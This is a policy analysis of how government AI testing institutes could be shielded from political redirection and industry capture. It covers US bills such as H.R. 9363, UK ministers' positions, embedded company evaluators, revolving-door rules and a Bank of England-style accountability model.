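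The IMF's board created the Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 as a standing office to review the Fund's past work. The Fund's management does not control the office, and its director cannot take a staff job at the Fund afterwards. In 2011 the office examined why the Fund had failed to warn of the global financial crisis. It blamed several causes, including groupthink and a general belief that a major crisis in the large advanced economies was unlikely. This diagnosis is close to what Barnett and Finnemore call insulation, and it came from an official body with access to internal documents.

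In 2014 the office reviewed its first decade in *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* and found that some weaknesses kept coming back even after it had identified them, including poor communication between departments and too little attention to countries' circumstances. If culture causes an organisation's mistakes, a critical report may change its procedures faster than its habits.

An AI institute could use a similar office to repeat a sample of old tests each year. The legislature should probably choose the office's head, because a minister who chose the evaluators could use them to discredit staff whose findings were unwelcome.

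### Giving reasons

Administrative law governs how public agencies make decisions. Courts and legislatures usually know less about a subject than the agencies they oversee, so this law relies heavily on procedure. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) summarises the law's main doctrines, though the paper is about how far people should let AI systems make governance decisions.

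Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. Agencies usually have to announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments. They also have to consider all the evidence and give their true reasons, and they cannot invent a better justification afterwards. Under "hard look review", a judge who cannot tell whether the science is right can still check whether the agency ignored evidence or hid its reasons.

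The duty to give reasons would suit AI institutes well. If an institute stopped testing AI models for biological weapons risks and its staff had to record the reason that day, an investigator could later see whether they had lost interest, received an order or lost access to a company's model.

However, American courts mostly apply these doctrines to decisions with legal force, and an institute that only tests and advises makes few of those. Tobacco companies sued the Environmental Protection Agency over a report on the dangers of second-hand smoke, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2002 because the report was not legally binding. The same reasoning would protect an AI institute from lawsuits by companies that dislike its findings, but it would also leave the public with little help from the courts if staff abandoned their mission. Congress would therefore have to write any duty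 to give reasons into the institute's statute.

Public comment works for guides to testing methods, and NIST already uses it for those, but it would be too slow for an evaluation that has to be finished in three days.

### The bills in Congress

MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to make the US institute's work permanent. But H.R. 9363, which his committee approved in June, would establish the institute in law for only five years (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026).

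The bill would give the institute some protection from redirection. It would have to stay within NIST and evaluate both American systems and those of foreign adversaries, so a commerce secretary who ordered it to test only Chinese models would be breaking the law. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The bill's "optional publication" clause would let the director, rather than the secretary, decide whether to release an evaluation. But the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. A secretary who disliked a report could replace the director, so the bill would not have prevented the publishing halt of 2026.

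The bill would protect companies more strongly than it protects the director. The institute could publish information provided by a company only with that company's consent, and no American government, federal or local, could use the information to regulate the company's related activity. These protections should encourage companies to be frank. But the bill does not make clear whether the results of the institute's own tests count as information from the company. If they do, companies could block unfavourable reports.

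The secretary would report to Congress every year on the institute's budget, goals and measures of success, but would not have to disclose how many evaluations the staff had completed or withheld. Requiring those numbers would add almost no burden and would help legislators notice all three threats.

The bill would also cap the number of technical experts the secretary could hire under special pay rules at 15. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* reports that members added tasks at the same meeting, including standards for AI agents and assessments of AI that does AI research on its own, but did not change the budget or the hiring cap. With many duties and few staff, the director would have to decide which duties to neglect, and staff drift is hardest to see in those decisions.

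Putting the mission in statute also raises the question of which mission, and the proposals differ:

- The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would have the institute help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. Companies would decide which of their information was confidential, and only the institute could see it.
- The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, includes speeding up the adoption of AI among the institute's purposes. It would also license private organisations to audit the developers of the largest models, and the institute would analyse their reports.
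- H.R. 8516, according to an extract on the legislation website Bill Sponsor, would include the "safety" of AI systems in the institute's purpose. The other bills leave that word out of theirs.

Passing either of the first two bills would protect the institute from the next commerce secretary, but it would also make much of Lutnick's 2025 rewrite harder to undo. The Senate bill could help limit capture. Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, lists rules for temporary staff on loan from outside government and audits by official inspectors.

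Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the Senate bill, went further in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan in which NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, government and outside groups would test them continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Cantwell has not yet turned the plan into a bill or settled how to enforce it. Compulsory standards would make the institute's staff less dependent on companies' goodwill but give companies a much stronger reason to influence the staff.

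### Powers for the UK institute

Compulsory access would do most to reduce the UK institute's dependence on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this reliance on goodwill. The Commons committee found that Britain had no power to halt a model's release and did not require companies to report incidents.

Ministers have been inconsistent about AI legislation. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government proposed a power to inspect AI companies. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He warned that Britain might lose access to overseas models if it passed its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)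 quotes his view that such a law needs several countries.

These positions are compatible if ministers want the power to inspect a model when something looks wrong, but not a duty to test every model. Some evidence also supports Reynolds. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market.

But Britain lost early access for 17 days in 2026 under the voluntary system, so avoiding legislation does not secure access either. A British law might not have helped then, because Washington had asked for the models to be withheld. Such a law would be more useful against a company that acted alone and wanted to keep its British customers.

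Legal powers also need enough people to use them. Narayan admitted that the first factory inspectorate was "insufficient to the scale of the challenge".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

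Private evaluators invited into a company can see how it trains a model and responds to warnings, whereas a government institute may get only a few days with the finished product. They also don't work for a minister, so they could still report if a government stopped its institute from publishing. But they depend on the company for access, and it may not renew the arrangement.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, which is a somewhat worrying precedent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision. Beim's 2009 report found that examiners were too deferential to banks, and one manager reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies could help prevent this, as could having a government institute repeat some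 of their tests.

American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators seems reasonable, but a long ban could do more harm than good. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because lawyers wanted to show their skill, although they found some signs of the opposite in Washington. An institute that already pays less than AI companies would also struggle to hire people if a long ban kept them from returning to those companies.

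### The case against independence

Statutory independence can make an institute slow to adapt. In May 2026 the US institute agreed to test models from three more companies without waiting for Congress. H.R. 9363 lists seven kinds of attack, such as "jailbreaks", that the institute must guard against, and some may look dated before the five years end. The bill lets the director take other necessary action, which reduces this problem but weakens the limits on staff.

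Companies may also be less open with a body that has legal powers. An engineer might informally mention a worrying test result to a government researcher but refer a regulator's question about it to a lawyer. This loss is hard to measure because there is no record of what companies would otherwise have shared.

The most serious objection to protected terms is democratic, because a director who has one could refuse to follow a newly elected government's priorities. Barnett and Finnemore's theory suggests that sincere experts could do this while believing they were only following the science.

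British monetary policy suggests a compromise. Ministers set the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor explains why in an open letter. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can overrule the Bank, but it must put the order before Parliament. These rules did not keep inflation from passing 11 per cent in 2022, but the public could see who was responsible for which decision.

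A law for an AI institute could similarly let ministers set its priorities, and even stop a publication, provided they did so in a signed order sent to the legislature within a few days. Under such a law, the American administration could still have halted the institute's reports in June 2026, but an official would have had to sign the order and give a reason. The law would not cover hints made by telephone, but it would give the director legal grounds to ask for them in writing.
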